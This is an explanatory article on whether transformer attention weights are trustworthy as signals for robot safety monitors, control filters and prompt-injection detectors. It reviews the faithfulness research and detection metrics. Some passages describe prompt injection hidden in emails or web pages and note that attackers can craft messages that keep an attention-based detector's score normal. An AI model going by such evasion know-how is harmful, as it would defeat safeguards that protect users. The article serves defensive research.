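# Is attention trustworthy enough to serve as a signal in safety-critical control?

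## What is an attention signal, and when does a safety decision depend on it?

Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's large language models and many systems that recognise images or steer robots. As it runs, a transformer computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each part of the input contributes at each step. Anyone with access to the network's internals can read these weights, often with almost no extra computation.

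*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and mentioned as a "side benefit" that attention might make models easier to interpret. Researchers have argued ever since about whether it does. From 2024 on, some of them still built safety mechanisms on attention weights: detectors for language agents that an attacker has hijacked, monitors that halt a failing robot, and a filter that picks out the objects a robot arm must not touch.

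Mechanisms like these make attention part of safety-critical control, which is the control of a system whose wrong or late actions can cause serious harm. A robot arm working beside a person is a standard example. An email agent with access to a bank account fits the definition less closely, but the harm from sending money to a thief can be about as hard to undo as the harm from a collision.

### From tokens to weights

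A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text, these are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cut each image into square patches and fed them to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. An image of H by W pixels has N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 196. A model that drives a robot can take camera patches and the words of an instruction in one sequence, and attention can then link a word to a patch just as it links two words.

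For every position in the sequence, the network computes three further vectors, using matrices that it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, compare the query to a request for information. The network matches it against the keys of the positions available to it, and the quality of each match decides how much of that position's value gets through. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

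Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The product QKᵀ gives the dot product of each query with each key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights for each query are positive and sum to 1. Multiplying by V takes the weighted average of the values.

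In an example with one query and three positions, the dot products might be 16, 8 and 0. The original transformer used d = 64, so it would divide them by √64 = 8 to get scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 14.2. Without the division by 8, the first position would get 99.97% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling because they suspected that a softmax this concentrated leaves gradients too small to learn from.

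Adding 100 to each of the three scores would not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A weight of 0.67 therefore means that the first key matched better than the other two, but not necessarily that it matched well. Because the weights have a fixed sum, putting a bottle next to a cup can lower the weight on the cup even if the cup matches as well as before.

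A transformer repeats this process many times. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own matrices and so its own attention weights. The layer merges the heads' outputs, runs them through a small feed-forward network and passes the result to the next layer. After the first layer, a position holds information from other positions as well as from the word or patch that started there. The original transformer had 8 heads in each attention block and stacks of 6 layers. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (Jeong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies NaVILA, a robot-navigation model with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. If a model of that size processes 1,000 tokens, and each token can draw on itself and every token before it, a single pass produces around 500 million attention weights.

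An attention signal is any number computed from attention weights and used to describe or decide something. Nobody reads 500 million weights individually, so anyone who refers to "the model's attention" has already chosen some heads, a query position and a way to combine the weights into such a signal.

### Four ways to boil the weights down

Attention share is the total weight that falls on one object, region or stretch of text. Objects in an image rarely line up with the patches, so Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, count each patch in proportion to how much of it the object covers:

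share of object o = Σ (weight on patch p × fraction of p that o covers)

Suppose the three positions in the example are image patches, and a mug fills the first and half of the second. The mug's share of the attention is 0.67 + 0.12, or 0.79. A large object gets a larger share just by covering more patches, so *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each object's share by its area in the image and compares densities.

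Attention entropy measures how widely a head's weights spread. For n positions with weights a₁ to aₙ, the normalised version is −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ / ln n. It is 0 when one position has all the weight and 1 when all positions have the same weight. The example gives 0.83 / 1.10, or about 0.76, which is fairly diffuse. Entropy doesn't depend on which positions get the weight, so swapping the mug's 0.67 with the knife's 0.09 would leave it at 0.76.

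Language agents call for a different number, because the usual worry there is prompt injection: an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read as data. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, observed that in certain heads a successful injection draws attention away from the user's instruction and towards the injected one. They defined a focus score as the attention that the last token of the input gives to the instruction, averaged over those heads. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that the published code computes something else, a ratio of attention on instruction to attention on instruction and data together:

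A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

A threshold tuned on the paper's formula won't work for the ratio, or vice versa. If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the instruction, 0.20 on the data and 0.50 on other tokens, such as the markers that separate turns, the formula gives 0.30 and the ratio gives 0.60. If the separators then absorb more weight, leaving 0.15 on the instruction and 0.10 on the data, the formula's score halves while the ratio stays the same.

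Gradient-weighted attention is meant to account for how the attention weights affect the output. The gradient is the rate at which a chosen output changes as one attention weight changes. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses a version that multiplies each weight by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, and averages the results over heads and layers. If the gradients in the example were 0.1, 2 and −1, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 would become 0.07, 0.49 and 0, and the middle position would have the highest value. The multiplication assumes that the output changes linearly with the weight, which is reasonable for a small change to a weight but much less so for removing it.

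### From a picture to a controller

Attention weights can be used in very different ways. One of the least risky is to draw a map that helps an engineer debug a model, since a misleading map only wastes an afternoon. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes a visualisation tool by Vig that draws lines between words, thicker for larger weights, and covers everything from the whole model down to single neurons. The paper reports that such maps are still widely used for debugging, despite the dispute over what they explain.

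Safety depends more on an attention signal when it triggers an alarm for an operator. An email assistant could compute the instruction-to-data ratio for each message and hold any message whose ratio falls below a threshold until a person has looked at it. The person can overrule the alarm, but will probably never see the messages that didn't trigger it.

If no person reviews the alarm, it becomes an automatic stop. Hung and colleagues specify their detector this way, with the algorithm rejecting any input that falls below the threshold. For robots, Darwish and colleagues built a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system while it operates and can trigger a response. Their monitor tracks gradient-weighted attention on the objects in the scene, compares it over time with the attention in a successful run, and stops the robot after three seconds of sustained deviation.

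In the most consequential use so far, a controller's constraints depend on attention. Park and colleagues built a filter, KNOWS, that adjusts a robot's movements to keep its gripper from hitting things. The gripper has to touch the object it is fetching, so the filter must exempt that object. It uses the weights of a single attention head to identify the object and treats everything else in the scene as an obstacle.

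A safety decision depends on an attention signal when a wrong value is enough to allow harm without any other failure. This depends more on how the signal is connected to the system than on the signal itself. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI-controlled equipment protected by non-AI safety functions. It defines six usage levels, from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to D, where separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function at all. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) gives an example of level D. An AI model predicts where leaking gas will spread and informs the operators, while a conventional emergency shutdown works independently and will still trip even if the prediction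 is badly wrong.

KNOWS looks much closer to A1. It has an emergency stop for moments when no safe movement exists, but the filter uses the same list of obstacles to determine what is safe. If the attention head wrongly exempts a glass vase, the vase is missing from that list, so the emergency stop will not protect it either.

### What each use needs from the signal

An engineer who wants to know why a model failed needs a faithful explanation, one that reflects what the output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from a plausible explanation, which is one that people find convincing. They warn of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but does not describe how the model reached it. Whether attention weights are faithful is disputed. Brauwers and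 Frasincar call each weight a "direct indication" of importance, whereas Eggen and colleagues write that weights do not directly determine outputs.

An alarm can work without faithfully explaining the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that illustrates this, though they meant it as a caution about user studies. It highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights are worthless as an explanation, since the highlighted tokens played no special part in the answer. Users still do better with the system, because nonsense highlights make them suspicious. It would be a perfect alarm, since it highlights punctuation exactly when the answer is wrong.

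So an alarm has to predict failure, but it doesn't have to explain it. A correlation alone gives no reason to expect that the alarm will work in a new kitchen or with a new model, so it has to be tested under the conditions of use. Faithfulness does not guarantee a good alarm, either. In most of the failures that Darwish and colleagues did not detect, the robot's attention was on the right object but the gripper physically missed it, so an accurate report of where attention lay would not have revealed a problem.

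An automatic stop needs the same predictive power, but the alarm must also come early enough to prevent the failure. Detection scores may not show whether it does, because many tables count an alarm as correct even if it goes off after the vase has fallen.

A control input has to be right at each moment. Park and colleagues run their filter 20 times a second. If a signal picked the right object in 99% of steps, and its errors fell at random, it would be wrong about once every five seconds. Their filter averages over recent steps, which helps but makes it react later when the target changes. If the filter mistakes the target for an obstacle, the robot avoids the object it should pick up, which spoils the task. Mistaking an obstacle for the target is more dangerous because it removes the protection around that obstacle. Park and colleagues lean towards the safer error by having the filter exempt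 no object when none leads clearly.

The KNOWS wrapper also has to meet a deadline. At 20 steps a second, it has 50 milliseconds for each step and takes 49.3 on average, which leaves very little room for a slow step. Reading the attention head takes only 0.8 milliseconds. Most of the rest is spent on the work that makes attention usable, which is finding the objects in the camera image and solving for a safe movement.

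Finally, the signal has to remain reliable under attack wherever attackers are likely. A robot in a locked laboratory may never encounter an attacker, but an injection detector is built to catch them, and an attacker who knows about the detector will write messages that keep its score normal.

### Two kinds of error, and what AUROC leaves out

A detector can fail in two ways. A missed detection is a failure or an attack that raises no alarm. A false stop is an intervention in a run that would have succeeded. If the alarm doesn't stop the run, this second error is usually called a false alarm. Darwish and colleagues report the following counts for two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, on the same simulated kitchen tasks.

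| Robot model | Failures stopped | Failures missed | Successes wrongly stopped | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 | 9 | 3 | 60 |
| π0.5 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 114 |

For OpenVLA, the monitor missed 9 of 67 failures (13%) and wrongly stopped 3 of 63 successes (4.8%). For π0.5, it missed none of the 11 failures, though that is a small sample, and wrongly stopped 5 of 119 successes (4.2%).

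The false-stop rates are nearly equal, but π0.5 fails less often than OpenVLA, so a larger share of its stops are false. With π0.5, 5 of 16 stops interrupted a robot that was doing fine, compared with 3 of 61 with OpenVLA. If a robot failed in 1% of its runs, a monitor with the π0.5 rates would wrongly stop about 42 of every 1,000 runs to catch 10 failures. People who have to restart the robot each time will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

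All these counts depend on where the designer sets the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless messages score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six pairings of an attack with a harmless message, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

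Attention signals can do well on this measure. Park and colleagues recorded the attention of one head over 80 robot episodes, 44 successful and 36 failed, without letting it influence control. The share of attention on the correct object early in the episode separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for attention entropy.

A stop, however, operates at one threshold, usually a strict one, while AUROC averages over all thresholds. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.82 for ProtectAI v2, a prompt-injection detector. The detector is a separate network trained to classify text and does not read the agent's attention weights. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless inputs raised an alarm, it caught 0.5% of the attacks, which is no better than flagging inputs at random. Some harmless inputs scored higher than nearly every attack,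 so any threshold high enough to let them through also let through nearly every attack. On the same data, a language model acting as judge had a modestly higher AUROC of 0.90, but it caught 57% of the attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

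## Do attention weights show what a model's output depends on?

The dispute over whether attention weights are faithful began in 2019, with experiments on networks much simpler than transformers. Most of the experiments used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text one word at a time, once from each end, while updating a running summary. It produces a hidden state for every word, a vector that can hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and passes their weighted average to a final layer, which outputs, for example, the probability that a film review is positive.

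Attention weights should be most likely to be faithful here, because each text gets one set of weights instead of hundreds, and only one step separates the weighted average from the answer.

### Swapping the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained LSTMs of this kind on twelve English text tasks. Seven were two-way classifications of texts such as film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes. The other five involved answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

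They compared attention with two other measures of importance. One was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which measures how far the prediction moves when the network is run again without a given word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order, 0 when the rankings agree on half the pairs and −1 when they disagree on all of them. A τ of 0.4 means agreement on 70% of pairs.

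The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08, for posts the network classified as about baseball rather than hockey, to 0.47, for discharge notes it classified as non-diabetic. For IMDB film reviews it was 0.37. Between attention and leave-one-out, the average ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Long texts contain many words that hardly matter, and the ranking of those words is mostly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two agreed considerably better on nearly every task.

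Attention agreed much more closely with gradients when a layer that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM, with τ ranging from 0.48 to 0.84. The LSTM's weaker agreement seems to come less from attention than from the hidden states it weighs, since an LSTM's hidden state for one word may mostly describe the words around it.

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights gave different predictions. They kept the rest of the trained network fixed, shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was close to zero, even when one word had held a large weight. They then used an optimiser to find, for each text, weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured this difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical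 sets of weights and 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For example, swapping the largest and smallest of the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a divergence of 0.25. For many texts, the optimiser found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69.

In one negative review, the network's attention was concentrated on the word *waste*, from "what a waste of time", and the network gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The optimiser moved the attention to *was*, and the probability was still 0.01. A person would probably trust the model after seeing the first attention map but not after seeing the second.

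The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the network had classified a patient as diabetic, altering the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to identify diabetes and the prediction depends on them.

### Removing the heaviest items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard. They expected attention only to rank the hidden states that go into the attention layer, not to explain the whole network. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating, with five or ten classes per dataset.

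They removed an item by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. In the networks whose final attention layer weighted whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one, as it should if the weights reflect importance. But in more than four fifths of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though that layer typically had ten sentences or fewer to weight.

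Serrano and Smith therefore removed items from the top of the ranking down until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with rankings by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight and by the product of gradient and weight, a form of gradient-weighted attention. Attention often needed fewer removals than the random order. But in every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

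Surprisingly many words also had to be removed before a decision changed. Some of the networks weighed hundreds of words directly, and for several combinations of network, dataset and ranking, at least half the documents kept their assigned class until nearly every word was removed. A softmax over hundreds of words tends to give only a handful a visible weight. A heat map would show that handful, but the decision would often stay the same without those words.

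In networks that did not mix information between words, it took far fewer removals to flip the decision, and attention ranked words at least about as well as gradients did. This fits what Jain and Wallace saw with their word-by-word layer. Attention is a better guide when each position still stands for its own word, which in a transformer is true only at the first layer. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

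### The case for the defence

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights. Their main objection was that a network computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with all its other layers, so the weights are not free parameters. Jain and Wallace changed the weights after training and fitted the new ones to a single text at a time, so there was no reason to think that any trained network would produce them. For an average IMDB review, the optimiser has 179 weights to adjust and one output to preserve, so its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

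They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTMs for six of the same classification tasks. The first was a baseline that fixed equal weights for all words. They scored the networks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against missed cases. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDB. On two news tasks and on SST, a set of short sentences from film reviews, F1 fell by less than 0.01. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they wrote, and dropped the news tasks.

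That removes some of the evidence against attention, since shuffling weights that a model doesn't use won't change its output. But it gives little reassurance to anyone who reads attention from a working system, because the classifiers that didn't use their attention weights still had excellent scores, and their heat maps would look much like any others.

For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies without any attempt to change it. The copies had similar attention weights on SST, but their weights differed widely for patients without diabetes. This variation made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable. It also suggests that an attention threshold tuned on one copy of a model may not suit another.

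For the third test, they trained complete networks to disagree with the original about attention while agreeing with it about the answers. The training minimised

change in prediction − λ × divergence between the two sets of weights

where a larger λ pushes the attention further away. Unlike the per-text search, this has to work for all texts with one set of parameters. It did work. On each of the four remaining tasks they found a network whose F1 was within 0.01 of the original's and whose weights had an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51. The appendix goes further. On IMDB, a network whose attention had almost no overlap with the original's (0.691) still scored 0.888, against 0.902. With the same λ, F1 on the diabetes task fell to 0.645.

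The fourth test was a diagnostic. Wiegreffe and Pinter took attention weights from one network and fixed them inside a much simpler one, which processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights record something real about which words matter, the simpler network should benefit. These are its F1 scores:

| Weights in the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
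| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself. The alternative weights were mostly poor, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than no weighting at all. For anaemia, the alternative weights had stayed closer to the originals. The diagnostic therefore shows that the LSTM's learned weights carry information about which words matter for the task, and that another network can use it, but not that the LSTM's own answer depended on those words.

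Later experiments narrowed the critics' case a little more. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same adversarial training to question answering and sentence inference, but it did not produce different attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) added a training objective that ties each hidden state more closely to its own word. Permuting the attention weights on SST then lowered the score by 18 to 20 points, compared with 5 to 7 for an ordinary LSTM. Designers can apparently train a model to depend more on its attention weights.

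Wiegreffe and Pinter still conceded that alternative attention exists for some tasks. They wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for the one true account of how a model connects inputs to outputs.

### Why use attention at all?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why researchers, most of whom wanted to know which input words mattered to a prediction, looked at attention weights when saliency methods exist to measure that. A simple saliency method multiplies a word's vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the word, and the product estimates how much the word contributed. Both calculations cover the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point on that path, where the vector at each position may already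 contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova also noted that researchers were judging attention by how well it matched gradients, when they could have used the gradients directly.

The usual defence of attention weights is that an ordinary run of the network already produces them, whereas gradients need a second, backward pass. Bastings and Filippova considered the extra computation small, and it is for a developer working offline, but a controller may not have time for it. The KNOWS filter has hardly any time to spare in each step, so a backward pass through the robot's model would almost certainly make the filter late.

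They still thought attention's role inside a model was well worth studying, but they doubted that findings from text classifiers would carry over to tasks that depend more on attention. They noted that equal attention weights substantially harm a translation model, while even random weights hardly hurt a text classifier.

### The same question in transformers

A transformer depends on attention far more than those classifiers did, because attention is its only way of moving information between positions. That could make the weights more faithful. But the information mixes again at every layer, and mixing seemed to make the weights less faithful in LSTMs.

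Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, looked at a property that the earlier experiments had ignored, namely whether a highlighted part of the input helps the answer or hinders it. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot mark a part that pushed the model away from its answer. The test takes the part with the largest weight, removes it, and computes

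ΔC = confidence in the answer with the part − confidence without it

If the weight is positive and ΔC is negative, the explanation fails, because the part it highlights was holding the answer back.

On VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images, raw attention failed 45% of the time, random weights 47%, and the best form of gradient-weighted attention 21%. On simpler attention models, many of them LSTMs, raw attention failed 31% of the time and gradient-weighted attention 7%. Failures generally became more common when Liu and colleagues added layers to some of the simpler networks.

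Raw attention found parts of the image that affected the model's output in either direction. Its ranking correlated at 0.36 with the measured size of each part's effect, compared with 0 for random weights. In safety monitoring, however, the direction of the effect can matter most. High attention on a knife could mean that the knife is making the robot move its arm towards it or keep its arm away.

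The magnitude of the gradient helps as well as its sign. On one set of image questions, raw attention failed 40% of the time. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient reduced the failure rate to 27%, and multiplying it by the full gradient reduced it to 6%. A monitor that uses gradient-weighted attention, like the one Darwish and colleagues built, therefore has a better basis than one that uses raw weights, but an error rate of 21% on transformers is too high to rely on it alone.

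Language models got a more demanding test in March 2026. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, averaged attention over all layers and heads, kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention and took away the rest. They then calculated how much of the prediction was left:

(score with kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty input 0.50, a difference of 0.28. With only *gorgeous* and *seductive* left, the two words selected by attention, the score is 0.72. That is 0.22 above the empty input, so the two words preserve 79% of the difference. Any two words might do as well, so Basu and Chakraborty repeated the calculation with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the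 attention-based choice beats, so 50% means that attention is no better than chance.

They tested seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026, on four English tasks. They also removed tokens in two ways, by deleting them and by infilling, which replaces them with tokens from other texts. Some of attention's win rates were:

| Model and task | Deletion | Infilling |
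|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, IMDB reviews | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek, SST sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, IMDB reviews | 44.0% | 38.3% |

These results show no obvious pattern. On the same film reviews, attention is an excellent guide to what Qwen's output depends on but a misleading one for GPT-2. Attention's win rate on GPT-2 also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 43% to 73% across five prompts for the same SST sentences.

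Gradients, which Bastings and Filippova had recommended, did worse than attention. With deletion, attention did worse than chance in 4 of the 28 pairings of model and task, and gradients did so in 14. Gradients often gave the highest score to an opening word such as *a*. Basu and Chakraborty tested only one gradient method on the full set of language models, so another might have done better, but we can't assume that gradients are the safe choice for a language model.

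They also checked whether people can recognise a faithful explanation. The sentence-inference dataset includes the words human annotators gave as reasons for each answer. In three models, the overlap between those words and the highlighted ones had practically no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in each). The samples were large enough that a correlation of about 0.14 would probably have shown up. An engineer who finds an attention map sensible has therefore learned next to nothing about whether it is faithful.

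### Moving attention in a running model

Researchers can also change where attention goes without removing tokens from the text. Dangal and Shakya did this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), using four language models of 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help relay context along a sentence. So they added a bonus to the attention score of each such token before the softmax, in every layer and head, and measured whether the models made better use of earlier text.

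The largest bonus, 2, raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though only two runs support that result. Dangal and Shakya concluded that attention mostly reflects processing that happens elsewhere, and that these tokens matter through the information in their hidden states.

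The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that more attention to a useful token does not necessarily mean the model makes better use of it. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before the softmax normalizes the weights, so a rise of 16 to 24% is small. Dangal and Shakya confirmed that rise only for tokens five positions apart, while several of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, since no training had adapted the models to the bonus. Nor does the lack of improvement show that attention had no effect, because OPT-1.3B's predictions did respond to the change in attention, in both directions.

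In Dangal and Shakya's results, models whose attention faded less with distance retrieved facts better, although they also report that the rate of fading does not predict retrieval. Between 5 and 80 tokens back, attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B, which ranked the right name above three decoys in 84% of trials at 80 tokens. The corresponding figures were 90% and 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 92% and 10% for GPT-2. Results from three models that differ in many other ways can't prove a connection, but they don't refute one either.

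### What deletion tests can show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from removing something and observing how the output changes. A review with 80% of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova warned that this alone may lower a model's confidence. A large drop can then be mistaken for proof that the missing words were important.

Comparison with random deletions solves part of the problem, because random deletions mangle the text too. It can completely change the conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from written chains of reasoning and measured the effect with and without this comparison. In one test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the supposedly important steps scored 0.95 on a standard measure of importance, but they beat random steps only 19% of the time, so removing almost any steps would have produced a high score.

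The result can depend on how the missing words are replaced. Deletion leaves broken sentences, while infilling keeps the length natural but may introduce words that point to a different answer. On sentence inference, Llama 3.2 clearly passes with one method and fails with the other. Replacing words with a blank token is even worse for this kind of model. In a small trial with GPT-2, attention's win rate was 60% with deletion and 13% with blanks. A result is much more trustworthy when deletion and infilling agree, as they do for Qwen on the same task.

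Comparisons can also be unfair when a test removes more words under one set of scores than another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. On IMDB reviews, attention did worse than random scores (0.052 to 0.132), but the test kept an average of only 17 words under attention and 80 under random scores. Huang and Chan corrected for this difference and tested attention from the last layer of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Averaged over five datasets, attention beat random scores when the test kept the high-scoring words (0.49 to 0.43 on one model and 0.46 to 0.37 on the other). When the test removed those words, the two were about level.

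A small effect is also hard to interpret when the input is redundant. If three sentences each reveal that a question is about sport, deleting any one of them changes nothing, even if the model uses all three. Serrano and Smith suspected that this explained many of the decisions that didn't flip in their experiments. So when deleting a part doesn't change the output, the model can produce that output without the part, but may still have used it when it was there.

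A robot's developers can take the mug off the table and run the camera again, which is better than blanking out pixels because it gives the model a natural image. The correct action may be different without the mug, so they would have to choose cases in which it stays the same.

### Which claims survived

The critics were right about the most common use of attention, because a large raw weight is not good evidence that the output depended on the input at that position. The defenders never really contested the correlations behind this criticism. In the transformers that Liu and colleagues tested, the input with the largest weight supported the answer hardly more often than expected by chance. A heat map alone should not count as a justification for a decision, even if it looks right to an expert.

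The stronger claim, that attention explains nothing because other weights would give the same answer, has not held up as a general rule. The most striking examples needed weights fitted to one text at a time, and some of the tasks hardly used attention. Researchers have trained networks with different attention and equal accuracy on several simple classification tasks, but the same training failed on question answering and inference.

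Defenders of attention can cite the well-established finding that training puts real information into attention weights. In some models, the weights very reliably identify the tokens the output depends on, but nobody has found a way to tell in advance which models those are. The result for Qwen is weak evidence about Llama, and a result for one prompt may not hold for the next. Anyone who wants to rely on attention therefore has to test their model on their task, and repeat the test when either changes.

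Most of the transformer results also come from crude summaries, such as an average over every head or the weights of the last layer. Safety monitors usually read a few heads, which their designers picked because those heads track something useful. An average over all heads could easily hide a reliable head, so the poor results for averages don't show whether a monitor that reads selected heads would work.

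## Why can a large attention weight have little effect?

Deletion tests show that an input can receive a large attention weight and still have very little effect on a model's output. This mismatch is largely due to how attention is computed, so it affects the single heads that safety monitors read as well as averages over a whole model.

### Short value vectors

After a head has taken its weighted sum of value vectors, a learned output matrix converts the result to the size that the rest of the network uses. Both steps are linear, so Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, could write a head's output for one query as

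output = Σ aⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, aⱼ is its attention weight, and f(xⱼ) is its value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. Position j therefore adds a vector of length aⱼ × ‖f(xⱼ)‖. If one position has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.08. If a second has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 5, it adds a vector of length 1, over twelve times as long. A heat map of the attention weights would show the first position as four times as important.

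Kobayashi and colleagues measured both factors in BERT, an early transformer language model with 144 heads. Many heads give very large weights to the special marker that separates two passages in BERT's input. The marker's weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave it a large weight mostly had a short vector for it. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no smaller, so BERT reduces the influence of common words in a way that attention weights don't show.

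The correction is to use aⱼ × ‖f(xⱼ)‖ in place of aⱼ. In a German-to-English translation model, this product matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights alone did. Computing it takes little extra computation for a monitor that reads one head, because the network has already computed the value vectors. The monitor only has to multiply each vector by the output matrix and compute the length of the result, which it can store for as long as the position stays in memory.

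However, lengths don't account for direction. Two vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions sum to zero, yet each still counts as 1. The corrected number also describes only the head's own output, which later layers may make little use of.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The middle position has the most weight in the first case and none in the second, but every later layer receives the same number.

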